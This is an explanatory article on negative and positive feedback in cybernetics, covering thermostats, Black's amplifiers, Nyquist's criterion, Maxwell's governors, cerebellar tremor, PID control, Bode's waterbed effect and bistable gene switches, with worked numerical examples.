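# Negative and Positive Feedback in Cybernetic Accounts of Stability and Runaway Behaviour

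## What feedback is and what makes it negative or positive

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) formed the word from the Greek for "steersman" in *Cybernetics*. The field's central idea is feedback, in which a change in a variable sets off a chain of causes that leads back to the same variable. This closed chain is called a feedback loop. Feedback is negative if it opposes the original change and positive if it enlarges that change.

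Negative feedback keeps a heated room, a steam engine or a human body near a steady state. Positive feedback causes the howl of a loudspeaker and drives other processes that build on themselves. Psychologists later used both ideas to explain motivation and addiction, and writers on artificial intelligence have argued over whether machines that hold quantities steady would be safer than machines that maximise something. A household thermostat can illustrate most of the terms used in these discussions.

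### A thermostat and a microphone

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C. This is the set point, the room temperature the regulator is meant to hold. The thermostat's sensor, a thermometer, reads 18 °C. The difference between the set point and the measured value is the error signal, here 2 degrees. The error switches on the furnace, which warms the room and so changes the sensor's reading, closing the loop. The error shrinks as the temperature rises, and at 20 °C the furnace switches off. If the room gets too warm, the furnace stays off while heat leaks outdoors.

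The thermostat works without information about why the room cooled. An open window and a cold night both produce an error, meaning a gap between the actual and set temperatures, and the furnace responds to this gap.

A microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker forms a loop. When someone coughs, the microphone picks up the sound, an amplifier strengthens the signal, the loudspeaker turns it back into sound, and some of that sound reaches the microphone again. This loop has no set point or error signal. The returning sound adds to what is already there, and if it comes back louder than it left, the next trip makes it louder again. Within a fraction of a second the system howls, and the howl grows until the amplifier can deliver no more power. Growth of this kind, which continues until a physical limit or something outside the loop stops it, is called runaway. The howl has a definite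 pitch because only some tones return in step with themselves, with their peaks aligned; others return out of step and partly cancel. Harold Black's *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (1934) describes the same problem in telephone circuits, where engineers called it "singing".

### Loop gain and the sign rule

Loop gain is the signed factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small deviation. Black wrote it as μβ, where the amplifier multiplies a voltage by μ and the return path multiplies it by β.

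If the cough comes back to the microphone in step and at half its strength, the loop gain is +0.5. The microphone receives the original sound, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, which adds up to twice the original. Turning up the amplifier until the loop gain is 1.2 makes the successive returns 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73 times the original. The tenth return is about 6 times the original and the twentieth about 38 times. The feedback is positive at both settings, but the sound runs away only at the higher one.

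When a loop does settle, a line of algebra replaces the series. Let *d* be the deviation that an outside disturbance would cause on its own, *L* the loop gain and *x* the deviation that finally results. The final deviation consists of the disturbance plus whatever the loop returns:

*x* = *d* + *Lx*, and so *x* = *d* / (1 − *L*).

With *L* = 0.5 this gives the doubling just described. (Many textbooks move the minus sign out of *L* and write 1 + *L* for a negative loop.)

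An example of negative feedback is a heater whose output varies smoothly with the error, rather than switching on and off like the furnace above. If each degree of error adds 0.8 kilowatts of heating, and each extra kilowatt eventually warms the room by 5 degrees, the loop gain is −0.8 × 5 = −4. A cold night that would have lowered the temperature by 10 degrees without feedback now lowers it by 10/(1 + 4) = 2 degrees. Those 2 degrees of error add 1.6 kilowatts, which restore the other 8 degrees. This assumes that the loop settles, which delay can prevent.

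Finding the sign of a loop requires no numbers. A link is positive if a rise in the cause raises the effect, and negative if it lowers the effect, with everything else held fixed. The sign of the loop is the product of the signs of its links. Minus signs cancel in pairs, as the teaching notes *Feedback Control* point out, so a loop is positive if it has an even number of negative links (or none) and negative if it has an odd number.

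The heated room has two links. A higher room temperature lowers the heater's output (minus), and a higher output raises the room temperature (plus). The product of the two signs is minus.

James Watt's governor for the steam engine has three. Two balls hang on rods at opposite sides of a rotating shaft:

- A faster shaft swings the balls higher (plus).
- Higher balls reduce the opening of the steam valve (minus).
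- A wider opening speeds up the engine (plus).

The loop has one opposing link, so it is negative. Wiener reached the same conclusion from the loop's overall effect, since the feedback "tends to oppose what the system is already doing".

Suppose a mechanic replaces the valve with a brake. Higher balls now press the brake harder (plus) and a harder brake slows the engine (minus), so there is still one minus and the engine stays under control. But if the mechanic connects the brake backwards, higher balls ease it off (minus), and the two minuses cancel. A small increase in speed then eases the brake, which increases the speed further.

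Whether feedback is negative or positive does not depend on how one describes the parts of the loop. Describing the valve by how far it is closed, instead of how far it is open, reverses the signs of both the link into the valve and the link out of it, so the product of the signs around the loop stays the same.

But the rule gives only the direction of the returning influence, not its size or timing, and it applies to one loop at a time. Four variables that each affect the other three form twenty loops (six with two links, eight with three and six with four), and some may be positive while others are negative.

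Black used a slightly different test, based on how feedback changes an amplifier's gain. Feedback multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − μβ), where μβ is the loop gain. Black called feedback positive if the size of this factor is greater than one and negative if it is less than one. For most purposes this test agrees with the sign rule, but the two disagree when a signal returns in step at more than twice its original strength. For example, a loop gain of +3 makes the factor one half in size, so the feedback is negative by Black's test even though each trip around the loop triples the deviation. Black knew that the formula alone was not enough to tell whether such an amplifier would oscillate on its own.

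### Criticism, praise and reinforcement

The sign of a feedback loop has nothing to do with the everyday use of "positive feedback" for praise and "negative feedback" for criticism. A teacher who praises a lagging pupil, and eases off once the pupil catches up, is part of a negative loop because the praise closes a gap. Criticism can be part of a positive loop, as when harsh remarks make a nervous musician play worse, which brings harsher remarks.

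Psychologists who study learning use "positive" and "negative" in another sense. Positive reinforcement adds something after an act, such as food, and negative reinforcement removes something unpleasant, such as the chime that stops when a driver fastens the seat belt. Both make the act more frequent. The adjectives refer to whether something is added or removed, not to the kind of feedback loop the act belongs to. For example, a hungry rat that presses a lever for food receives positive reinforcement, but the loop is negative because each mouthful reduces the hunger that drives the pressing.

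### Whether a ball in a valley counts

"Any closed chain of causes" is a very wide definition. The course notes *Artificial Intelligence, The Very Ideas* quote the philosopher John Haugeland's comparison of three balls, which rest on a flat surface, at the bottom of a rounded valley and on top of a rounded hill. All three are in balance until something nudges them. On the flat surface, a nudge produces no new force, so there is no feedback. In the valley, gravity pulls the ball back towards the bottom, which Haugeland counts as negative feedback. On the hilltop, gravity speeds the ball away, which he counts as positive feedback.

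The sign rule supports his claim. In the valley, a displacement to the right produces a force to the left (minus), and a force moves the ball in its own direction (plus), so the feedback is negative. Still, putting a ball in a valley in the same class as a thermostat is odd. In 1956 the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a disagreement over what should count as feedback. Practical experimenters complained that on the mathematicians' definition even an ordinary pendulum has feedback, between its position and its momentum, which struck them as somewhat mystical. The mathematicians answered that the theory would become chaotic if feedback existed only where an actual wire or nerve carried it.

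The experimenters have a point, because a thermostat differs from a ball in a valley in several ways. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early cybernetics paper, argued that information travels around these loops and that energy is irrelevant. That fits the thermostat, where a weak signal from the sensor releases a large flow of heat from a separate fuel supply, but not the ball, which returns using energy from the push that displaced it. Changing the temperature a thermostat maintains takes a turn of the dial, while changing where the ball comes to rest means reshaping the ground. A thermostat's sensor can also break while the furnace still works, and nothing in the valley corresponds to such a failure.

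But requiring a separate sensor is awkward too. A definition of feedback should easily cover Watt's governor, whose balls both register the engine's speed and supply the force that moves the valve. It seems better to keep the wide definition, since the same mathematics applies with or without a separate sensor, and to use "set point" and "error signal" only for systems that measure a variable and act on its difference from a target value. The ball in the valley then has negative feedback and a resting place, but no set point.

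### From the steam governor to *Cybernetics*

Watt fitted his governor to steam engines in 1788. Eighty years later the physicist James Clerk Maxwell (1868), in *On Governors*, published what Wiener regarded as the first significant paper on feedback mechanisms. Part of it deals with the leftover error in the heater example, where the room stayed 2 degrees too cold. Maxwell considered a regulator whose braking effect is proportional to the excess speed. If *P* is the driving power, *R* the resistance, *V* the normal speed and *F* the strength of the regulator's response, the machine settles at

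speed = *V* + (*P* − *R*) / *F*.

More driving power therefore makes the machine run permanently faster, though a large *F* keeps the increase small. Maxwell wanted to call such devices "moderators", and Watt's invention was one of them. A governor in Maxwell's stricter sense keeps increasing the resistance while the speed is too high and keeps reducing it while the speed is too low, so it can stop adjusting only when the machine is at its normal speed.

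Black worked on long telephone lines, which needed many amplifiers in series, so small drifts in each added up to a large change over the whole line. He built an amplifier with about 40 decibels more gain than necessary, a ten-thousandfold excess in energy, and then removed the excess by feeding part of the output back to oppose the input. According to IEEE Cincinnati's *Scanning the Past*, he sketched the design on a blank page of *The New York Times* and had a working demonstration by December 1927.

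Negative feedback lowers an amplifier's gain but makes it steadier. The gain with feedback is μ/(1 − μβ), where μ is the amplifier's own gain and β is the fraction of the output fed back, negative when its sign is reversed. Suppose the amplifier alone multiplies a voltage by 10,000 and the return path feeds back one hundredth of the output with its sign reversed, so that the loop gain, μβ, is −100. The whole circuit then multiplies by 10,000/101, or about 99.0. If ageing parts cut the amplifier's own gain by 10 per cent, to 9,000, the circuit multiplies by 9,000/91, or about 98.9, a loss of only about 0.1 per cent. The loss is small because the result depends almost entirely on the return path, which can be built from simple, steady components. Black reported similar improvements in practice. When the supply voltage rose from 240 to 260 volts, the gain of his amplifiers changed by less than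 0.01 decibels, against about 0.7 for a conventional design. A field trial at Morristown, New Jersey, ran seventy of them in a row.

Work on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War extended the idea of feedback from amplifiers to behaviour. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were working on how to aim the guns at the place where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Human gunners and pilots were parts of the system, so they had to consider how people control their movements. They concluded that voluntary movement depends on feedback. A person who picks up a pencil does not command particular muscles. The nervous system continually receives information about how far the pencil is from being picked up, and the movement reduces that amount at each stage. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth supplied medical evidence, a tremor in which patients overshoot whatever they reach for,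 and the three wrote a paper. The historian Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes the paper as central to the foundation of the field.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour by what goes into an object and what comes out, whatever the object is made of. It defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then divides behaviour repeatedly, each time subdividing the class named first in the table.

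| Division | What decides it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active or passive | Whether the object itself is the source of the energy in its output | A thrown object is passive, and so is a soaring bird |
| Purposeful or purposeless | Whether an observer may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful; a roulette wheel and a clock are not |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the act while it is under way | A machine that steers towards a moving light uses feedback; a snake striking at a frog does not |
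| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object extrapolates the path of its goal | A cat runs to where the mouse will be; an amoeba follows the source it reacts to |

Predictions are classed by order, according to how many paths must be foreseen. The cat predicts only the mouse's path, while someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. The first division of the classification excludes the ball in the valley, because the ball supplies no energy of its own.

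People build clocks for a purpose and clocks run in an orderly way, but the hands do not move towards a final condition, so the purpose belongs to the maker. The torpedo is different because reaching the target is part of how it works.

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also described some purposeful behaviour, such as a snake's strike, as having no feedback. The two statements are consistent only if the first counts signals the snake receives before it strikes and the second refers to signals during the strike. They admitted that their definition of "purposeful" was vague. They used the narrower and more precise term "teleological" for behaviour controlled at each moment by the error, meaning the difference between the object's present state and the final state that counts as its goal. Teleology was in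 disrepute because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. Control by error avoids this problem because the error exists in the present. A thermostat is teleological by this definition, a conclusion that later critics resisted.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also separated two engineering uses of the word "feed-back". In the broad use, some of a machine's output energy returns as input. They gave the electrical amplifier as an example and called the feedback in such cases positive. Their description of amplifiers was already out of date, since Black had published a negative-feedback amplifier nine years earlier. In the restricted use, which they adopted, the margin of error relative to a goal controls the behaviour, and the feedback is negative.

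Wiener's 1948 book brought these ideas together under the name "cybernetics". He chose the name partly in honour of Maxwell's paper, since "governor" comes through Latin from the same Greek word for steersman. He grouped the thermostat, which stabilises temperature, with Watt's governor, which stabilises speed, the steering engine of a ship, which stabilises the position of the rudder, and the hand reaching for a cigarette. Some of his feedback loops include a person. In a railway signal tower, for example, each switch and signal is connected to an indicator that shows the signalman whether it has actually moved. Wiener also warned that a badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house oscillate violently.

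## When negative feedback keeps a system stable and when it does not

A feedback loop can oppose every deviation and still make the deviations worse, as Wiener's badly designed thermostat does. Whether this happens depends on how strong the correction is and how late it arrives. Engineers have good reasons to want strong correction, and these are easiest to see in an amplifier.

### What strong feedback buys

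Black's formula for the gain of an amplifier with feedback takes only two lines to derive. Suppose the amplifier multiplies its input by *A*, and a return path carries a fraction *B* of the output back and subtracts it from the incoming signal. If the signal is *x* and the output is *y*, the amplifier receives *x* − *By*, so

*y* = *A*(*x* − *By*).

Collecting the terms in *y* gives *y*(1 + *AB*) = *Ax*, and the whole circuit therefore multiplies its input by

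*y* / *x* = *A* / (1 + *AB*).

The loop gain here, including the minus sign, is −*AB*. Halving the amplifier's gain, *A*, barely changes the gain of the whole circuit. With *B* = 0.1 and *A* = 1,000, the circuit multiplies its input by 1,000/101, or 9.90. If *A* falls to 500, it multiplies its input by 500/51, or 9.80, a loss of about 1 per cent.

Feedback does not protect the return path in this way. If *B* drifts from 0.1 to 0.11, the circuit multiplies by 1,000/111, or 9.01, a loss of 9 per cent. Black noted that feedback neither improves nor worsens the effect of changes in this part of the circuit. The corresponding part of a thermostat is its thermometer. If it reads 1 degree too high, the furnace holds the room 1 degree too cold, however strong the correction.

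Feedback also reduces the distortion an amplifier adds. Suppose the amplifier adds distortion *n* to its output. Then *y* = *A*(*x* − *By*) + *n*, which rearranges to *y* = (*Ax* + *n*) / (1 + *AB*). The loop divides both the distortion and the wanted signal by 1 + *AB*, but the engineer can restore the signal by increasing the input. Black measured distortion 75 decibels below the signal at full load, compared with 35 for a conventional amplifier of similar size, which is a ten-thousandfold improvement in energy.

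Do the Math's *The Magic of Feedback*, a blog post on electronics and ecology, describes how negative feedback corrects distortion in an audio amplifier. An operational amplifier is a chip that multiplies the difference between its two inputs by roughly a million, but it supplies too little current to drive a loudspeaker. Transistors can supply several amps, but they distort badly, partly because they give no output until the input passes a threshold. The designer therefore puts the transistors inside the feedback loop, where the chip amplifies the difference between the wanted signal and their output and uses the result to drive them. When the transistors give no output near zero, the difference grows and quickly pushes the drive voltage past the threshold. The designer doesn't have to calculate the distortion in advance, but the method works only if the chip can respond faster than the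 distortion changes.

### Corrections that are too large or too late

Let *x*(*t*) be the deviation from the set point at step *t*, and suppose that at each step a regulator subtracts *k* times the deviation:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*) = (1 − *k*)·*x*(*t*).

For every positive *k*, the correction has the opposite sign to the deviation, so the feedback is negative. But *k* determines what happens to a deviation of 1.

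| *k* | Deviation at steps 0 to 4 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.063 | Smooth return |
| 1.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, 0.063 | Shrinking swings |
| 2.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.38, 5.06 | Growing swings |

With *k* = 1, the regulator removes the deviation in a single step. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots, but each overshoot is smaller than the deviation before it. At 2, the deviation alternates between 1 and −1 for ever. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last, so the loop runs away.

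Now let the regulator work from a reading that is one step old:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*−1).

Without the delay, *k* = 1.2 settles quickly: 1, −0.2, 0.04, −0.008. With the delay, and no deviation before the start, the same *k* gives

1, 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91, 1.29, −1.01, −2.55.

The problem begins at the third value, where the deviation is already slightly below zero. The regulator is still responding to the earlier reading of 1, so it pushes the deviation down by another 1.2. This correction had the right sign when the reading was taken, but by the time it acts, it moves the deviation further from zero.

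We can find the limit by looking for a solution that is multiplied by the same factor *z* at each step. Substituting it into the delayed rule gives *z*² − *z* + *k* = 0. For *k* above ¼ the two roots are a complex pair, so the deviation oscillates. The roots have equal size and their product is *k*, so each has size √*k*, and the swings grow or shrink by this factor at every step. For *k* = 1.2 the factor is about 1.095. The swings die out only if *k* is below 1, so a single step of delay halves the limit from 2 to 1. At *k* = 1 exactly, the deviation repeats 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 without end. Two steps of delay lower the limit to about 0.62 and three steps to about 0.45, so a regulator with older readings has to make smaller corrections to stay stable.

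### Nyquist's criterion

Telephone engineers met the same problem in amplifiers, where they could not count steps. Harry Nyquist, in *Regeneration Theory* (1932), called a circuit stable if a small disturbance that itself dies out produces a response that dies out. He began with the puzzle that circuits with loop gains of about −100 worked well, even though a disturbance of 1 would seem to come back as −100, then as 10,000, then as −1,000,000, with a sum that never settles.

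The naive sum goes wrong because it leaves out the time a signal takes to build up. In Nyquist's simplest example, a circuit with a single capacitor, a disturbance fades at some rate *a* if there is no feedback. With negative feedback of strength *c*, the original disturbance and its successive trips round the loop contribute

1 − *ct* + (*ct*)²/2 − (*ct*)³/6 + …

all multiplied by the fading factor e^(−*at*). Single terms can become enormous, but the series adds up to e^(−*ct*), which shrinks, and shrinks faster the stronger the feedback. With positive feedback all the signs are plus, the series adds up to e^(*ct*), and the disturbance no longer dies out once *c* reaches *a*.

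Most circuits have more than one source of lag. Any disturbance is a mixture of waves of different frequencies, and the same delay affects some of them more than others. A delay of a tenth of a second is a small part of a cycle for a wave that takes ten seconds to complete one, but half a cycle for a wave that takes a fifth of a second, which is enough to exchange peaks and troughs. Negative feedback also inverts the wave, so at this frequency the two reversals cancel and the feedback reinforces the wave instead of correcting it. If the wave returns at least as large as it left, the oscillation sustains itself or grows. For the system to be stable, the size of the loop gain at that frequency must therefore be below one.

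The two step-by-step rules fit this criterion. With the delay, the wave that returns in step has a cycle of six steps and comes back multiplied by *k*, so the limit on *k* is 1. Without the delay, the wave that returns in step has a cycle of two steps and comes back multiplied by *k*/2, so the limit is 2.

Wiener worked through a series of loops with gradual lags, such as a room that takes time to warm up. Each lag weakens fast waves and delays them by less than a quarter of a cycle. One or two lags therefore never add up to half a cycle, and the loop is stable at any strength of feedback. Three identical lags reach half a cycle at the frequency where each delays the wave by a sixth of a cycle. At that frequency each lag also halves the wave's amplitude, so together they reduce it to an eighth, and the loop stays stable as long as the gain for slow disturbances is below 8.

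A pure delay is much more dangerous because it holds a wave back without weakening it, so the limit on the size of the loop gain falls to 1. For example, a heater that can also cool might have a loop gain of −4 and face a cold spell that would otherwise lower the room's temperature by 10 degrees. If its whole effect arrived after a fixed delay, the room would be 10 degrees too cold, then 30 too warm, then 130 too cold. A real room warms gradually, which is why the same gain can hold the error to 2 degrees.

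The criterion in words is a shortcut for Nyquist's full rule, which uses a plot. At each frequency, the loop gain has a size and a timing shift, which together fix a point on a plane. The point traces a curve as the frequency rises from zero, and the engineer adds the curve's mirror image. For the circuits Nyquist considered, the system is stable if the point +1 lies outside the resulting figure. (Textbooks that keep the minus sign separate use −1.) The shortcut agrees with the full rule as long as the timing shift always moves in one direction as frequency rises. If the shift reverses direction, a wave can return in step and larger than it left while the circuit remains stable. Raising the gain of such a circuit can take it from stable to unstable and back to stable, so lowering the gain can make a stable circuit oscillate.

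Feedback systems often become unstable at frequencies outside the range they are used for. Black's telephone amplifiers usually started singing, or oscillating on their own, at such frequencies, so he had to control their timing far above and below the range that carried calls.

### Governors that hunt

Engineers say a regulator is hunting when it swings back and forth around its set point. Steam governors had this problem long before amplifiers did. Maxwell explained in 1868 that a disturbance to a governed machine can grow steadily, die away steadily, or oscillate with swings that grow or shrink. A governor is good only if disturbances die away, with or without oscillation. Inventors overlooked the oscillations because they naturally focused on how the machine was designed to act.

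Maxwell's evidence came partly from a governor with adjustable regulating power, built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin. As Jenkin raised this power, the machine returned to its normal speed more and more quickly, until the governor broke into what Maxwell called a "dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk. Such motion grows until the governor reaches the end of its travel.

Maxwell reduced the question to a cubic equation. Let *M* be the inertia of the machine, *m* the inertia of the governor's moving part and *Y* the friction on that part. Let *F* be the strength of the response to excess speed and *G* the braking added for each unit the part moves. The machine settles only if

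(*F*/*M* + *Y*/*m*) · *Y*/*m* > *G*/*m*.

With *M*, *m* and *F* all set to 1, the condition is (1 + *Y*)·*Y* > *G*. When the friction *Y* is 1, the braking strength *G* must stay below 2, and when the friction is 2, it must stay below 6. With no friction, the governor is unstable at any braking strength, so a mechanic who makes every joint run freely can make it unstable. Maxwell's remedy was to attach a weight to the governor and hang it in a thick liquid, which resists the swings but has no effect once the weight is at rest.

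Maxwell could not find the complete conditions for equations of higher degree and hoped that mathematicians would take up the problem. His Cambridge colleague Edward Routh did, and his more general solution won the Adams Prize in 1877, with Maxwell as an examiner, according to the James Clerk Maxwell Foundation's *Governors and Feedback Control* (2015).

### Tremor as over-correction

Patients with damage to the cerebellum may show nothing wrong while they sit still. When such a patient tries to drink a glass of water, the hand swings past the mouth, then too far back, in widening sweeps that spill the water. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with a machine that steers towards a moving light. If the machine overshoots badly, it receives a stronger stimulus to turn the other way, so it overshoots again by more. They explained that poorly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies,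 the condition Nyquist had identified. The two cases seemed so alike to them that they suggested the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

Wiener compared this patient with another who lacks feedback from the legs because late syphilis has damaged the part of the spinal cord that carries sensation from them. This second patient has strong muscles but watches the ground while walking, kicks each leg forward and cannot stand blindfolded. A lost signal and a badly proportioned response therefore produce visibly different disorders, as one would expect if movement depends on a feedback loop.

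Similar symptoms do not establish a shared mechanism, since a rhythm generated inside the brain could also shake a hand. A brief push to the limb can help tell the two apart. The push should shift the timing of later swings if the tremor arises in a loop that runs through the limb, but not if the brain generates the rhythm independently. Physiologists tried this on a monkey after cooling its cerebellar nuclei to produce a tremor during movement, and the push shifted the timing partway. Similar pushes had little effect on the tremor of a patient with Parkinson's disease. These results fit the idea that feedback through the limb contributes to cerebellar tremor, but it is probably not the whole cause.

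Tremor is also only one of the signs of cerebellar damage. *Physiological basis of cerebellar dysmetria* describes the classification that textbooks took from Gordon Holmes, who studied gunshot injuries in 1917. The classification also includes misjudging distance and breaking movements into separate parts. Too much gain could explain overshooting, but it is harder to see how it would break a movement into parts.

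Neuroscience still treats the cerebellum as part of a control loop. Howlett and Paulus (2024), in *Out of control*, review research that places it in a feedback circuit with the frontal and parietal cortex. They also describe how a controller can cope with late and noisy readings by combining each one with a prediction of the present state. Many neuroscientists think the cerebellum supplies such predictions for movement. If they are right, damage to it would leave the brain relying on old readings to correct movement, and a strength of correction that was safe before could become too great, as *k* = 1.2 did above.

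### Proportional and integral correction

A proportional controller makes its correction a fixed multiple of the present error. Maxwell's "moderators" work this way, and so does the heater that leaves a room 2 degrees too cold. Better tuning cannot remove that error, because the room needs extra heat throughout a cold night and the controller supplies it only while there is an error. Howlett and Paulus give the example of a ship in a steady current, which has to stay slightly off its heading to keep the rudder turned against the current.

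An integral controller, such as a governor in Maxwell's stricter sense, adds up the error over time and makes its correction proportional to the total. Suppose again that a cold night lowers the room by 10 degrees and that each extra kilowatt warms it by 5 degrees. Every hour the controller raises the heater's output by 0.1 kilowatts for each degree of error, and the room settles within the hour. The initial error of 10 degrees adds 1 kilowatt, which halves the error to 5 degrees. That error adds another half a kilowatt, which leaves 2.5 degrees. As the error approaches zero, the extra output approaches the 2 kilowatts needed to offset the cold, and it stays there because the correction depends on the accumulated error.

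This controller is equivalent to the rule *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*), with *k* = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If it added 0.5 kilowatts per degree, *k* would be 2.5, and the room's temperature would swing further from its set point every hour. Removing the lasting error does not prevent runaway and often makes it more likely, because an accumulated correction persists after the error that produced it is gone.

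Wiener's example of automatic steering shows that negative feedback can fail to keep a system stable whatever the gain. If the error in a ship's course determines how *fast* the rudder turns, the rudder keeps turning the same way for as long as the ship is off course. It therefore reaches its greatest angle just as the ship returns to its heading, and carries the ship past it. The usual remedy is a second loop that feeds back the rudder's own angle, so that the rudder's *position* follows the error in course.

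Maxwell's equations for governors contain a similar trade-off. A governor with no friction never comes to rest after a disturbance. If it could, its machine would have made exactly as many turns as if nothing had disturbed it. Enough friction lets the governor settle at exactly the right speed, but the machine may end up some fraction of a turn ahead or behind.

Many industrial controllers combine proportional and integral correction with a derivative term, which depends on how quickly the error is changing. As a ship swings back towards its intended heading, the error falls quickly, and the derivative term eases the rudder before the ship reaches that heading. The term acts like friction on a pendulum, allowing a higher gain without overshoot. Howlett and Paulus trace this three-part method to 1922 and to studies of how human pilots steered naval ships.

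### The trade-off Bode proved

Even a well-tuned loop makes some disturbances worse. With *k* = 1, the hourly heating controller removes a constant disturbance in one step. But if the weather alternates, pushing the room 1 degree too warm one hour and 1 degree too cold the next, the correction for the warm hour arrives in the cold hour and adds to the cold. The room then swings 2 degrees either side of its set point, compared with 1 degree if there were no controller. The controller reduces disturbances with cycles longer than six hours, enlarges those with shorter cycles, and leaves six-hour ones at their original size.

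Hendrik Bode, who like Black and Nyquist worked at Bell Laboratories, proved that clever design cannot avoid this exchange. For a wave of frequency *f*, let *S*(*f*) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance, which is the size of 1/(1 − *L*), where *L* is the loop gain at that frequency. A value below one means that the loop suppresses the disturbance, and a value above one means that it amplifies it. If the system is stable both with and without feedback, and the loop gain falls off quickly enough at high frequencies, then

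∫ ln *S*(*f*) d*f* = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero upwards.

Suppression makes the logarithm negative and amplification makes it positive, so the two must balance. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing the surface down in one place raises it in another. Suppose a designer cuts all disturbances below 1 hertz to a tenth of their size. If the loop spreads the resulting amplification evenly over the next 10 hertz, disturbances there grow by about 26 per cent. If it spreads the amplification over only 2 hertz, they become more than three times as large. A good design puts the amplification where disturbances are rare or harmless.

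*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 1989), the first Bode Lecture of the IEEE Control Systems Society, dealt with these limits. They are stricter for a system that would run away without feedback, such as a stick balanced on a fingertip. The integral is then positive and proportional to how fast the deviation would grow without feedback, so amplification must exceed suppression overall. A 15-centimetre pencil tips over about two and a half times as fast as a metre rule, which is one reason it is much harder to balance.

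## How positive feedback leads to growth, switching and runaway

A pencil balanced on its point falls because the further it leans, the harder gravity tips it. Some positive feedback loops run away like this, but many don't, and the loop gain explains much of the difference. The runaway examples have given positive feedback a bad reputation. In a 1979 text that appears online as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Feedback*, the French scientist Joël de Rosnay wrote that a positive loop left to itself "can lead only to the destruction of the system". He thought that unless negative loops controlled it, the system would either explode, as in a chain reaction, or grind to a halt, as in a bankruptcy.

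### Loop gains below and above one

A loop with a gain *g* between zero and one enlarges a disturbance of 1 to 1/(1 − *g*), so the cough in front of the microphone doubled at a gain of 0.5. After *n* trips round the loop, the deviation has reached 1 − *g*ⁿ⁺¹ of its final size. The closer the gain is to one, the larger the final deviation and the longer it takes to build.

| Loop gain | Final deviation | Trips needed to reach 90 per cent of it |
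| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 229 |

This growth stops without a negative loop, because each return is smaller than the last. Spending in a town can work the same way. If people who receive money spend 60 per cent of it with other local people, an extra £100 of spending eventually levels off at a total of £250.

A loop gain just below one is useful but hard to maintain. Some early radio receivers fed part of their output back in step with the incoming signal, which could multiply the gain of a single amplifying stage by a thousand. This required a loop gain of 0.999, and if that drifted up to 1.001, the receiver began to oscillate, so operators had to keep adjusting the receiver.

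At a gain of exactly one, every return is as large as the original disturbance, and the total grows by the same amount on each trip. Above one, each return is larger than the last. With *g* = 1.2 the formula gives −5, but this is only the point at which the disturbance and the loop would balance, and the system moves away from it as the pencil moves away from the vertical. The deviation keeps growing until it meets a limit, uses up what sustains it or sets off a negative loop. An amplifier reaches its maximum power, a fire runs out of fuel, and a growing population of rabbits feeds more foxes, which eat more rabbits.

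### A loop that works as a switch

Loop gain often changes as the deviation grows, and this can give a system two places to settle. Imagine a cell that makes a protein which promotes its own production. Let *x* be the amount of protein. It breaks down at a rate equal to *x*, and the cell makes it at a rate that is tiny when the protein is scarce and levels off near 2.5 when it is plentiful:

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + 2.5*x*² / (1 + *x*²).

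The amount is steady when production equals breakdown. One solution is *x* = 0. For the others, dividing by *x* gives *x*² − 2.5*x* + 1 = 0, so *x* = 0.5 or 2.

| *x* | Breakdown | Production | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Falls to 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Balances, but any nudge upsets it |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.66 | Rises to 2 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Stays |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.25 | Falls to 2 |

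The system is bistable, meaning that it has two stable states, here at 0 and 2, with a threshold between them at 0.5. The loop gain is the extra production that one more unit of protein causes, divided by the extra breakdown it causes, which equals 5*x*/(1 + *x*²)². This is 0 at the lower state, 1.6 at the threshold and 0.4 at the upper state. The feedback is positive at every amount above zero, but it is strong enough to cause runaway only between about 0.22 and 1.2.

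A temporary input can therefore cause a lasting change. Suppose the cell starts with no protein and an outside source adds protein at a rate of 0.5. If the supply stops after one unit of time, *x* has reached about 0.42 and falls back to zero. If it stops after one and a half units, *x* has passed the threshold and rises to 2 on its own, where it remains as a record of the earlier supply.

The cell is harder to switch off than on. A steady supply of about 0.105 is enough to push it out of its lower state, but it stays in the upper state when that supply ends. Returning it to the lower state requires removing protein at a steady rate of about 0.275. Engineers call this dependence on past states hysteresis and use it deliberately. In one kind of computer memory, two amplifiers hold each other in opposite states, which stores a single bit. The household thermostat, which served as the first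 example of negative feedback, often contains a switch that snaps open or shut by positive feedback.

### Thomas's two rules

In the late 1940s, the biologist Max Delbrück proposed that mutual inhibition could explain how cells become different types, as Katz (2026), in *The Planar Case of Thomas' Positive Circuits Conjecture*, recounts. If two genes each suppress the other, the loop has two negative links and is therefore positive. The cell can settle with the first gene active and the second silent, or the other way round. Around 1980 the Belgian biologist René Thomas generalised the idea in two conjectures:

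- A system can have several steady states only if it contains a positive loop.
- A system can keep oscillating only if it contains a negative loop.

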